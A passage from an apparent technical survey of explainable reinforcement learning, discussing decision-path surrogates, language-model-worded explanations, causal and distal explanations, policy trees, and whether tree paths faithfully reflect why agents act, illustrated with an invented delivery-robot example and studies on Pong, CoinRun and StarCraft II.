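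The researchers asked participants to look for false information, but the study found no significant link between the explanations that contained hallucinations and those that participants marked (odds ratio 1.6, p = 0.61). This estimate is too imprecise to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have done no better than chance or may have noticed quite a lot. Still, a designer should not count on users to catch the errors.

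### Newer models and automatic checks

Most of these results come from older language models. The accuracy figures in the 2025 paper are the same as those in *Understanding Your Agent*, so they were obtained with GPT-4 in 2023. The other three models whose explanations GPT-4o ranked are no newer. Current models probably make fewer mistakes about coordinates and walls, but they still have to guess the goal if the prompt contains only a path, and a more capable model may just write a more convincing guess.

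*ReShap* includes a path from the game MsPacman that a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put into words. The path has three tests on unnamed features produced by an image network. Prompted for a reason specific to the game, Gemini wrote that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. It did not invent details about ghosts or food, but a reader learns little more from its explanation than from the path.

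Gemini also wrote that the agent recognised the state as a "high-certainty scenario". It based this on the leaf, where the agent had taken action 7 in 75,899 of 76,141 training states, or 99.7 per cent. This figure measures how often the agent took action 7 across the leaf, not how certain it was in any one state. The network could have preferred action 7 by a tiny margin in each state where the agent took it. Conversely, the delivery robot charged in 60 per cent of the training states in its leaf, but its network may have chosen clearly in each. *ReShap*'s study with 50 participants does not help to assess Gemini's wording, because the participants read the tree itself.

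Other recent systems use language models differently. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use five cooperating language-model agents to match a user's question to an explanation tool, run the tool and describe the result. They report high accuracy in matching questions to tools, but this doesn't measure whether the description keeps to the tool's output. *Translate Policy to Language* trains a language model to explain policies, using rewards meant to reflect how people judge explanations. If people readily accept plausible but wrong explanations, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants did, such training could reward plausibility more than truth.

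A language model may also have learned enough about a popular game to explain a move without using any data on the agent. When given only the current state, GPT-4 named the Rescue strategy correctly 90 per cent of the time in near states, which shows that general expectations can produce mostly correct answers when the agent happens to meet them. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* examines how the prompt, the model and the description of the environment affect explanations of agents' failures.

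*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) also provides evidence against letting a language model find the reason by itself. The paper studies behaviour trees, which are structured programs that control robots, not surrogate trees fitted to an agent. The researchers gave language models all the information that their own causal method used, but even the larger model rarely recovered the intended reason. It seems safer to let an algorithm extract the conditions and use the language model only to word them.

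A program can then check the wording. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes such a check for explanations of predictions about students. Every feature in an explanation must appear with its observed value and the amount by which it raised or lowered the prediction, and the program must be able to trace every number to the original analysis. When preparing training examples, the researchers repair any explanation that fails until it passes.

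For the delivery robot, a similar audit would reject "the charger was 30 metres away", because the recorded distance is 25. It could also flag the sentence that presents distance as a reason to charge, since distance lowered the share of charging. But "to avoid running flat" contains no number and no feature of the state, so the program would have nothing to compare it with. Checking that claim requires information about the agent's goals, which an engineer has to get from outside the path.

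## Adding goals and later actions to a path

A decision path contains only features of the present state and the present action. CART fits the tree to pairs of states and actions, without the rewards that followed, and ignores the order of the pairs. Shuffling the delivery robot's 100 recorded pairs would still produce tree A. No path through tree A can therefore include the breakdown that charging prevents or the parcels that the robot delivers after charging. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) make this criticism of surrogate trees in general, arguing that a tree that predicts only the next action leaves out expected reward and change over time.

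### What people mention when they explain an agent

Madumal and colleagues looked for evidence that people care about goals and later actions. They showed 30 participants agents playing StarCraft II, along with a plain description of the behaviour, an explanation based on states and actions, or a causal explanation that included the agent's goals. Each participant then watched eight new examples of behaviour and explained them in their own words, which produced 240 explanations. The researchers coded these by theme. Participants referred most often to the agent's actions and features of the state, followed by later actions. Goals were also common. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack.

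The task may have encouraged participants to explain actions by what the agent would do next, because they wrote their explanations while predicting its next action. Some had also just read causal explanations that named goals. The study shows that people readily explain actions this way, but it doesn't show that they understand less when an explanation leaves out what the agent will do next.

The psychologists Hilton and McClure call explanations of this kind *opportunity chains*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident. For the delivery robot, charging enables further deliveries, and the deliveries earn reward. Madumal and colleagues call the enabled action *distal*, and their *distal explanation model* adds this action and the agent's goal to a decision path.

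### Combining the path with a causal graph

The goals come from an *action influence graph*, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) introduced. Each node is a feature, and an arrow from one feature to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. The StarCraft graph covers a simplified game with nine features and four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a marine and attacking. The number of allied units, for example, depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a marine. Nodes without outgoing arrows are the *reward variables*, which in this game are the numbers of destroyed enemy units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs by hand for this game and all their other tasks.

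The model explains an action in five steps:

1. Follow the tree for the current state and list the features tested on the path.
2. In the graph, start at the feature that the action changes and follow the arrows to the reward variables. This route is the action's *causal chain*.
3. Keep only those features on the path that also lie on the chain.
4. Add the reward variables as the agent's goal.
5. Predict a later action, and add it if it belongs to the same chain.

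In one example, the agent builds a supply depot. The path tests the number of allied units and the number of barracks, so the explanation without the graph is that there are 4 allied units and 1 barracks. Adding the graph keeps the allied units but replaces the barracks with the goal, which is to destroy more units and buildings.

The paper's description of step 3 gives a different result, which keeps barracks and drops allied units. The example is correct on this point, because the chain for building a supply depot runs from supply depots to allied units and then to the reward variables, while barracks are on the chain for building barracks. But the example contains a different error, because elsewhere in the paper the path to this action requires more than 2 barracks. With only 1, the tree's action would have been to build barracks.

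Madumal and colleagues use step 3 to remove features that have no causal relevance to the action. But here it removes the test on barracks, which decided between building a supply depot and building more barracks. "There are 4 allied units" is true in both cases. The goal is also the same, because every chain in the graph leads through an attack to the same two reward variables. A user would learn how many barracks the agent had only by asking why it did not build barracks, since barracks lie on the chain of that action.

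### Predicting the action that comes later

A *recurrent neural network*, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, predicts the distal action. Madumal and colleagues train it to predict the next action on a causal chain, using sequences of states and actions that end with the chain's last action, which in this game is always an attack.

Their definition of a distal action is stricter because it requires the later action to depend on the present one, which a record of what came next cannot establish. The support for the word "enable" in an explanation comes from the hand-drawn graph, since nobody tested whether the agent could have attacked without the earlier action.

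In another example, a user asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks. The answer is roughly that the agent has fewer allied units than the optimal 18, so it trains a marine to enable an attack, with the goal of destroying units and buildings. The example has 10 allied units in the actual state and 5 in the altered one, so neither value matches the 18 in the answer. The word "optimal" is also wrong, because a threshold in a surrogate tree only marks where the tree's action changes.

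Madumal and colleagues report no accuracy for the recurrent network. They train it on the same saved steps as the tree, so some sequences may come from policies that the agent no longer follows. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes a method that avoids this by discarding every saved step at which the finished agent would act differently. The method groups states that the agent treats alike and estimates how often the agent moves from one group to another, so a user can see a decision alongside the steps likely to follow it.

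A later action adds less to an explanation when the agent has few actions available. The delivery robot has only two, so "it charged so that it could deliver" would fit every charge it makes.

### Whether the additions helped people

Madumal and colleagues tested the model with 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the *adversarial* scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks an enemy. In the *rescue* scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the *collaborative* scenario, the agent and the participant build a series of structures that lets them create an elite unit.

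Every participant went through all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations from the 2019 model and one with distal explanations. The pairing of scenarios and explanation types varied between participants, with 30 people for each combination. Participants watched clips of the agent and could ask why it had or had not taken an action. They then watched four new clips and chose the next action from three options or answered "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

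| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Participants did significantly better with distal explanations than with none in all three scenarios. The advantage over causal explanations was significant only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.297 in the adversarial scenario and p = 0.095 in the rescue scenario). The paper also reports 50 per cent for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but only 53 per cent is consistent with its test statistics. These tests appear to treat all 120 answers in a group as independent, although each participant gave four. Separate t-tests on the scores led to the same conclusions about distal explanations.

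In the collaborative scenario, unlike the others, participants had to choose their own next action, and the right choice depended on the agent's goal. An explanation that includes the agent's upcoming action may nearly reveal that choice. This could account for much of the 31-point advantage over causal explanations, but Madumal and colleagues leave the reason open.

Participants' ratings showed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, participants gave distal explanations the top mark for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understanding 40 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 23 per cent for causal explanations. Only one of the eight comparisons in the other two scenarios was significant.

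No group saw the decision path alone, so its contribution is unknown. Causal explanations also include the goal, so the goal alone cannot explain why distal explanations did better. The difference must come from the values on the path, the later action, or both, but participants received these together. A group that saw only the path and the goal would have shown how much the later action adds.

### What the filter can hide

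Step 3 uses the graph of how the game works to correct the tree's description of what the agent does. This is safe only if the agent ignores features that don't matter in the game.

Recall the warning lamp on the delivery robot's casing, which lights whenever the battery is at 20 or below. Suppose that the makers now connect it to the network as a third input. The lamp and the battery always agree during training, so the network may learn to rely on the lamp. "Lamp lit" and "battery at most 20" also divide the recorded states identically, and CART could use either as the last test in tree A. If it uses the lamp, the path at battery 15 and distance 25 is

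battery ≤ 40, distance > 10, lamp lit

An engineer then draws a graph in which charging raises the battery level and a higher level prevents breakdowns. The lamp and the distance are not on this chain, so the filtered explanation includes only the battery level of 15 per cent and the goal of avoiding breakdowns. It sounds more sensible than the full path, but it omits the cue that the robot followed. If the lamp fails, the robot will keep delivering at 15 per cent, and its owner would not expect this from the explanation.

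The same graph would also remove a needed condition from tree A's path. At battery 30 and distance 5, it would leave only "battery at most 40". The robot charged in 60 per cent of the training states that satisfy this rule, compared with all of those on the full path.

Madumal and colleagues measured how well the tree agrees with the agent but did not test the filter against the agent. Listing the removed conditions separately would be safer than deleting them, because a feature on the path but not on the chain may be an accident of the training data or a cue that the agent follows. It may also mean that the graph lacks an arrow.

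*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) shows why missing arrows matter. It describes a graph learned for a version of StarCraft II with six features, from data recorded while the agent trains. The graph has an arrow from supply depots to barracks, because the agent needs a supply depot before it can build barracks. With such an arrow, the chain for a supply depot would also run through barracks, and step 3 would have kept both conditions in Madumal and colleagues' example. However, the learned graph lacks the requirements for building more workers, because the agent had not explored that action enough to reveal them.

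*CausalXRL* (2026) estimates one graph from many recorded episodes and another for a particular experience, with a strength for each arrow. Learning a graph avoids building it by hand, which Madumal and colleagues accept may be infeasible in larger domains. But a graph of how actions affect the game, such as the one from 2023, doesn't show which features the agent responds to.

### Building value and change into the tree

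Bewley and Lawry change how the tree grows instead of filtering its paths. Their record contains states, actions and rewards in order. For each time step they compute V, the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, and D, the change in each feature by the next step. A good split should now make the groups more uniform in the action, in V and in D. Let Q_A, Q_V and Q_D be the reductions in impurity for the three, each divided by its impurity at the root so that they are on the same scale. The algorithm picks the split with the highest

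Q* = θ_A·Q_A + θ_V·Q_V + θ_D·Q_D

where the weights θ are the engineer's choice. Setting θ_A to 1 and the others to 0 gives an ordinary surrogate tree.

Each leaf stores an action and the averages of V and D over its training states. It also stores how often the agent moves to each other leaf, and after how many steps on average. A path through such a tree can therefore end with an action, the reward that usually follows, and the region the agent will probably enter next.

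One test uses a car that accelerates left or right on a straight road with a wall at each end. The features are the car's position and speed. Besides single actions, the tree can explain why an action changed between two steps. For example, the car began to accelerate left because its position had reached 1.48. The tree can explain expected reward in the same way. The value would have been 0.3 or less if the position had been at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024.

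In LunarLander, a tree with 450 leaves showed that the agent collected more reward when it approached the landing zone from the left. It took a wider route from the right, sometimes missed the zone and had to shuffle along the ground. A tree fitted only to actions contains neither the reward difference nor the route.

A tree must divide a limited number of splits among the three aims. In the road environment, trees that weighted the aims equally needed more leaves to predict actions almost as well as trees fitted to actions alone. The difference in action prediction was largest at about 50 to 100 leaves. The equally weighted trees fell further short in predicting value, compared with trees fitted only to value.

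The paths may also gain tests that are irrelevant to the action. Tree A has one leaf for all states with the battery over 40, because the robot always delivers there. A robot at 95 per cent can probably expect more reward than one at 45, so a tree that takes value into account might split this region at 70. The path for delivering at 95 would then include "battery over 70", although the robot delivers on either side of 70. An engineer could remove this condition with the check for minimal sufficient conditions.

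The value V measures only what followed the action, so adding it to a path does not add a goal. Bewley and Lawry did not test their explanations on users.

### Paths made of actions

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, put the future into the path itself. The nodes of their *policy tree* are actions instead of tests, and a path from the root to a leaf is a sequence of actions that the agent may take from now on. Building the tree requires a simulator of the environment and a policy that the engineer can query:

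1. Make many copies of the present state, and simulate the agent's action in each. This action is the root.
2. Query the policy for its next action in each of the resulting states.
3. Group the copies by that action, and make each group a child node. If the tree has no room for a rare action, move its copies to the group whose action is closest in value by the policy's own estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each group until it has too few copies or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

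Each node shows the share of copies that reached it, an estimate of future reward and examples of states that lead to its action.

Suppose an engineer simulates 100 runs of the delivery robot from battery 15 and distance 25. All of them start with *charge*. The next action is *deliver* in 90 runs, so the estimated probability that the robot will deliver next is 90 per cent. In the other 10, the robot charges again because the charger had lost power. The engineer can also use the simulator to test whether charging *enables* delivering, by making the robot deliver at battery 15 and counting how often it runs flat. Madumal and colleagues' recurrent network can't be used to test this, because it learns only from sequences that occurred.

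Mern and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that decides the order in which cities start vaccinating in a simulated epidemic. They made the network follow the trees from 100 random starting states, and it scored 1.6 per cent worse than it did without them. A surrogate built with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, scored 23.0 per cent worse. The comparison favours the trees, because the network still chose among the actions that a tree allowed, whereas the linear model apparently had to choose without the network. The small loss shows that leaving out rare actions lowers the score only slightly, but not that a person with only the tree could have chosen as well.

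Randomness in the environment makes policy trees less accurate. In a grid world, following the tree caused no loss when every move succeeded, a loss of 4.4 per cent when 90 per cent of moves succeeded, and a loss of about 8 per cent (standard error 4 percentage points) when 70 per cent succeeded.

A policy tree does not show why its first action was chosen. The robot's tree starts with *charge*, and no test on battery or distance comes before it. In the epidemic example, the average state at each node shows that the network tends to pick cities with many susceptible people over the most heavily infected ones. Mern and colleagues explain that this gives the vaccine time to take effect. That purpose is plausible, but they inferred it from the averages, much as a language model infers "to avoid running flat" from a path.

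An engineer could use both kinds of tree to explain the robot's charging to a user. The decision path shows that the battery was at 20 per cent or below, and the policy tree shows that the robot will probably deliver next. If the robot's makers trained it with a penalty for running flat, the engineer can mention that too, without claiming that it was the robot's reason for charging.

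## Whether the path is the reason the agent acted

Someone who says the delivery robot charged *because* its battery was at most 20 and the charger was more than 10 metres away could be making any of four claims. The claims range roughly from weak to strong, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | For the delivery robot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same action here | The tree and the robot both charge in this state | One recorded action |
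| Same action throughout the region | The robot charges whenever the battery is at most 20 and the charger is more than 10 metres away | The robot's actions in many states from the region |
| Dependence on the same features | The readings for battery and distance made the robot charge | The robot's actions after somebody changes a reading and leaves the rest alone |
| Same goal | The robot charged to avoid running flat | The robot's actions where this goal and other possible goals call for different actions |

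The matching-action check supports only the claim about this state. The claim about the region is false for the robot, which kept delivering in 80 of the 200 test states in that region. The leaf's own agreement rate is the relevant measure, and *ReasonX* (2026) also uses it for surrogate trees.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the features the agent's choice depended on, whereas agreement means only that the tree and the agent choose the same action. The literature does not distinguish the two. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if the cases that match it receive the output it explains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate faithful if it equals the model on every input in the domain of interest, not only on a finite sample.

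This last standard would largely settle the question of dependence. If the tree and the robot chose the same action for every combination of readings, changing a reading would have the same effect on both. Agreement on recorded states doesn't guarantee this, because the changed state may not be in the record. But even if a tree copied the robot perfectly, an equivalent tree could give a different path, and dropping unneeded conditions does not always make the paths match.

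### Two trees with the same behaviour

Here is *tree B*:

- Distance at most 10?
  - Yes: battery at most 40?
    - Yes: **charge**
    - No: **deliver**
  - No: battery at most 20?
    - Yes: **charge**
    - No: **deliver**

Trees A and B choose the same action in every state, so they have the same agreement rate on any test set, and observing the robot could not provide evidence for one over the other. CART grew tree A because the battery test had the larger gain at the root. A program that searched for the shallowest tree would return tree B, which needs at most two tests.

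| State | Tree A's path | Tree B's path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 15, distance 25 | battery ≤ 40, distance > 10, battery ≤ 20 | distance > 10, battery ≤ 20 | charge |
| Battery 30, distance 25 | battery ≤ 40, distance > 10, battery > 20 | distance > 10, battery > 20 | deliver |
| Battery 70, distance 25 | battery > 40 | distance > 10, battery > 20 | deliver |

At battery 15, merging the two battery limits makes the paths identical. At battery 70, the paths still differ, and only one of them includes distance. Neither path has unneeded conditions that could be dropped to make them match. Without "distance over 10", tree B's rule would cover battery 30 and distance 5, where both trees predict charging. Each rule is true of both trees, but the rules describe two overlapping regions around the same state. The program that fitted the tree therefore determines whether a visitor is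 told that the robot delivered partly because the charger was far away.

A minimal sufficient condition stated in exact values avoids this problem. "Battery = 70" fixes the action in both trees, whatever the distance. Whether a condition is sufficient depends only on which action the tree takes in each state, so this explanation doesn't change with the tree's layout, although it is narrow.

Thresholds can also exist only in the tree. The network in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* balances a pole by varying its force smoothly. The tree distilled from it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it did so by switching rapidly between distinct levels of force as the state crossed thresholds. "The angle passed this value" therefore correctly explains the tree's push, but the network's force changes gradually and need not have a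 switching point.

### How much refitted trees differ

Trees A and B are invented. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, measured how much real imitations of the same controller differ. They recorded hand-written controllers playing 10,000 episodes each of CartPole and LunarLander, then trained trees on the recordings five times per setting.

These were *soft* trees, in which each test uses a weighted sum of all the features to give each branch a probability. An explanation follows the most probable path. Some of the trees were ordinary soft trees, and others were the researchers' own *cascading* trees, in which one tree combines the features into a few new ones and a second uses these to choose the action.

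The measure of difference matches each weight vector on one side of the comparison with the most similar one on the other. For vectors l₁, …, l_M and x₁, …, x_N it is, in essence,

D = (1/2N) · Σₙ minₘ ‖lₘ − xₙ‖₁ + (1/2M) · Σₘ minₙ ‖lₘ − xₙ‖₁

where ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between weights. D is 0 if every vector has an exact counterpart. For scale, the researchers also computed the distance to trees with random weights. The controller for LunarLander can itself be written as a tree, so they could compare the imitations with the original as well.

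| Task | Tree and depth | Agreement (%) | Distance to another imitation | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | soft, 3 | 94.5 | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| CartPole | cascading, 1+2 | 95.4 | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| CartPole | cascading, 2+2 | 96.6 | 0.19 | 1.03 | – |
| LunarLander | soft, 4 | 85.4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander | cascading, 2+2 | 88.2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
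| LunarLander | cascading, 3+3 | 90.4 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On CartPole the imitations were fairly similar to each other. On LunarLander the distance between them was more than half their distance from a random tree. As the last column shows, the imitations' tests were about as far from the controller's own tests as from a random tree's, even though the imitations chose the controller's action 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

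The distances probably overstate the problem. Reversing all the signs in a test and swapping its branches leaves the tree's behaviour unchanged, but the measured distance between the two versions is large. The researchers therefore also compared explanations directly. Three soft trees of depth 5, with agreement between 95.9 and 97.9 per cent, assigned visibly different importance to the features over the same episode of LunarLander. This was true for all three methods the researchers used to calculate importance.

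Making soft trees readable also reduced agreement. When the researchers kept only the largest weight in each test, agreement for the CartPole tree of depth 3 fell from 94.5 to 50.0 per cent, the level expected from choosing between two actions at random.

Ding and colleagues conclude that imitation with soft trees is not suitable for interpreting the original agent. The evidence is less direct for CART, because soft trees start from random weights and can end up different when trained on the same record, while CART gives the same result unless the record changes or the program breaks ties at random. The experiment does show that explanations can differ considerably even when the agreement rate is high.

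### Features that always go together

Trees A and B at least use the same readings. Now suppose the robot also has a clock, and both its network and the surrogate tree receive the hours since it last charged. The robot's rounds are regular, so in all recorded states "over 4 hours since charging" is true exactly when the battery is at most 20. In the state to explain, the battery is 15, the distance is 25, and the clock reads 5 hours.

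*Tree C* is tree A with its last test replaced by "over 4 hours since charging?". As with the warning lamp, the new test divides the recorded states exactly as the old one did, so tree C also matches 92 of the 100 recorded actions. But the path now ends with "over 4 hours since charging", and a reader would conclude that the robot charges on a schedule.

At battery 30, distance 25 and 5 hours, tree A predicts that the robot will deliver and tree C predicts that it will charge. A robot that had stood idle for an afternoon could be in that state, but this one may never have been. If it has not, we cannot tell from the record whether the network's choice depends on the battery or the clock.

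Statisticians call this multiplicity the *Rashomon effect*. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), Leo Breiman introduced the name to statistics in 2001, taking it from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of one crime. Models that perform about equally well on a task can base their predictions on different features.

Agents can differ from each other in the same way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks, varying only the random seed, to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach, to establish that 82 of the networks behaved identically in the task, so no record of the taxi at work could distinguish them.

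The researchers ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each affected a network's output. The rankings differed, though only modestly in the 21 that the paper prints. In all 21, the flag for the end of a run comes first, followed by fuel and the taxi's two coordinates in varying order. The flag presumably has the same value whenever the taxi still has a move to choose, so the ranking may not reflect which features determine that choice. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers gave more jobs to five networks that were identical over five jobs. The table shows the probability, in per cent, of completing all the jobs.

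| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |

A likely cause is that one feature, the count of completed jobs, reached values it never had in training. The experiment shows that behaviour can be identical in one setting and very different in the next, but it does not show that the differences in ranking caused the failures.

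Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations become "underdetermined". The 82 networks produce the same record on their own runs, so CART would fit the same surrogate tree to all of them and explain each action with the same path. If two of the networks depend on different features, that path cannot be faithful to both. DAgger might fit different trees to them, because it also queries the agent in states that only the tree reaches, but it does not seek out states where the networks act differently.

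### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports agents that relied on a cue of this kind. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching either one.

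The researchers' agents choose actions based on a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between two objects. The researchers trained a small network on this list, then used VIPER to distil the network into a tree, which played the game. In the Pong state that they print, the path tests the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignores the ball. This was unexpected, so they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. The agent's score dropped to the level of random moves, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks that play from pixels.

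Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays for good reasons. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

This is a success for decision paths, but the tree itself was the player, so its path was bound to contain features it used. For the pixel-based networks, the evidence comes from hiding the paddle. A surrogate tree fitted to one of these networks could have tested the ball's height instead and still matched the network's actions almost as often, and its explanation would have been the one readers expected.

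Hiding the paddle also has a weakness as a test, because a screen without an opponent is unlike anything in the network's training and might impair its play for that reason alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a variation called LazyEnemy that leaves the paddle on the screen. While the ball travels towards the agent, a program keeps overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory with its previous value, so the paddle stops following the ball. Agents do worse in this version too, which makes unfamiliarity a less plausible explanation.

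Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to other Atari games. An agent may score lower in a changed game simply because the new version is harder, even if it had not relied on the wrong cue. They therefore chose changes that should make the games easier, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game, and checked this with human players. The players' scores rose in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents they tested, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

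They infer that the agents select the right actions for the wrong reasons. For most of the games, the scores don't fully support this inference. If people find a change easy, the task is no harder, but a network may still fail because the screen differs from those it was trained on. LazyEnemy is better evidence because it breaks one known correlation and changes little else.

### Testing what an action depends on

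An engineer who can query the delivery robot can break such links deliberately. Suppose the engineer keeps the distance at 25 and combines two battery readings with two clock readings. Four different robots would be compatible with the link between battery and clock in the record:

| Battery | Hours since charging | Only the battery matters | Only the clock matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
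|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | charge | charge | charge | charge |
| 30 | 5 | deliver | charge | charge | deliver |
| 15 | 3 | charge | deliver | charge | deliver |
| 30 | 3 | deliver | deliver | deliver | deliver |

Only the combinations in the top and bottom rows occur in the record, and there all four robots act alike.

*Changing a named feature* checks whether a condition on the path mattered. Tree A's path includes the battery, so the engineer raises the reading from 15 to 30 and leaves the clock at 5 hours. If the robot now delivers, its choice depended on the battery. The path also includes the condition that the charger is far away. The robot charged in all 18 recorded states with the battery at most 40 and the charger within 10 metres, so it would probably still charge at battery 15 if the charger were 5 metres away. If it did, this charge did not depend on the charger being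 far away.

*Changing an unnamed feature* checks for omissions. The engineer sets the clock back to 3 hours and leaves the battery at 15. If the robot delivers, tree A's path omits something the choice depended on. Zhang and colleagues infer without this test that their agent is choosing to ignore visible rubble, because one of their paths checks only whether rooms are unexplored. They knew this was true because they had written the agent's strategy themselves. With a trained network, somebody would have to remove the rubble and see whether the action stayed the same.

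Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence. If a low battery and a long time since charging are each enough to make the robot charge, and both are present, then changing only one has no effect. The engineer has to change both together to find that they matter. The queries also have to be repeated from many states in the leaf, because the robot's action varies there even without any intervention. The engineer can then report how often changing the battery level changed the action.

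*Sampling the region* tests whether the rule on the path holds for the agent. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* reports the rate of false positives on loan and credit data, where a false positive is a case that matches an explanation but gets a different output from the model. The rate was 0 for several kinds of rule-based explanation and between 3.33 and 19.78 per cent for LIME explanations, depending on the dataset. The researchers use this rate to measure faithfulness, but a rule can hold without exception even if it relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one the model uses.

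The result also depends on where the samples come from. In states from the robot's ordinary rounds, the battery level falls as the time since the last charge increases, while states generated from the path's conditions alone would include some with a low battery soon after charging. If the robot had charged in all 200 sampled states, the true rate of exceptions could still have been as high as about 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), even among states like those sampled.

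*Refitting the tree* on fresh or resampled records shows how much the path depends on the sample. If some of the new trees use the battery and others the clock, the records don't show which one the network used. A path that never changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that breaks ties in favour of the feature listed first would choose the battery every time if it came first, whatever the network used.

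*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that near-perfect stability is often a by-product of an inflexible surrogate. It measures stability as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means identical direction. Three kinds of surrogate mostly scored above 0.95, but on one dataset the ordinary decision tree had an R² of only 0.562, compared with 0.920 for the neural decision tree. The robot's two-leaf tree would behave the same way, explaining nearly every charge by "battery at most 40" and never mentioning distance.

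None of these tests shows what an agent's goal is. That requires situations in which different goals lead to different actions. Delfosse and colleagues describe an experiment by di Langosco and colleagues in which agents trained on levels of the game CoinRun that always had a coin at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end took the same moves. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents went past it to the end of the level.

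In the game Kangaroo, background knowledge can suggest the wrong goal. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay there and do that. A language model that knew the story and was given only a decision path could easily explain a step as part of the rescue.

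### What a path cannot name

The tests above assume that the features include whatever affects the agent's choice, but they may leave out what the agent remembers. Fitting a tree to pairs of states and actions assumes that the policy is *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Suppose a robot with a memory has just found the charger occupied. It might deliver at battery 15 and distance 25, then charge in the same state an hour later. A tree that tests only battery and distance has to give the same action and path both times. The best remedy is to add the remembered fact to the features, if the engineer can work out what it is.

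A path can also leave out an agent's internal planning. Some agents, such as Dreamer, learn a model of their environment and plan in imagination, as Blüml and colleagues put it. A robot of this kind might compare two imagined rounds and charge because one of them ended with a flat battery. A tree might still predict that choice perfectly from the battery and the distance, but its path would contain only the inputs to the plan and not the comparison that helped produce the choice.

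A network can also construct features that the tree lacks. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents only the properties of single objects, removing relations such as distance from the inputs. Agents that used a neural network did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, because a network can recompute a distance from two positions, while agents that used a decision tree did worse in six. If a surrogate tree receives only positions, its path can test where each paddle is even when the network responds to the gap between them. The reader would have to notice that several conditions on positions together amount to a condition on distance.

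### When a useful explanation is enough

Zhang and colleagues accept that no explanation of this kind is guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation "only needs to be faithful enough to be *useful*", and that the faithfulness required depends on its purpose and audience. They compare their explanations to the mental models people use to explain the behaviour of other people, pets and robots, which are not fully accurate but still let people plan their own actions successfully.

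The defence works well for *prediction* under ordinary conditions. While the robot keeps to its regular rounds, the battery and the clock change together, so a person who believes tree C will predict the same actions as one who believes tree A. People's improved predictions of the search-and-rescue agents are evidence of such a benefit. But usefulness has to be shown for the particular path. In the robot's leaf, the rule is right only 60 per cent of the time, so it is of little use there even for prediction.

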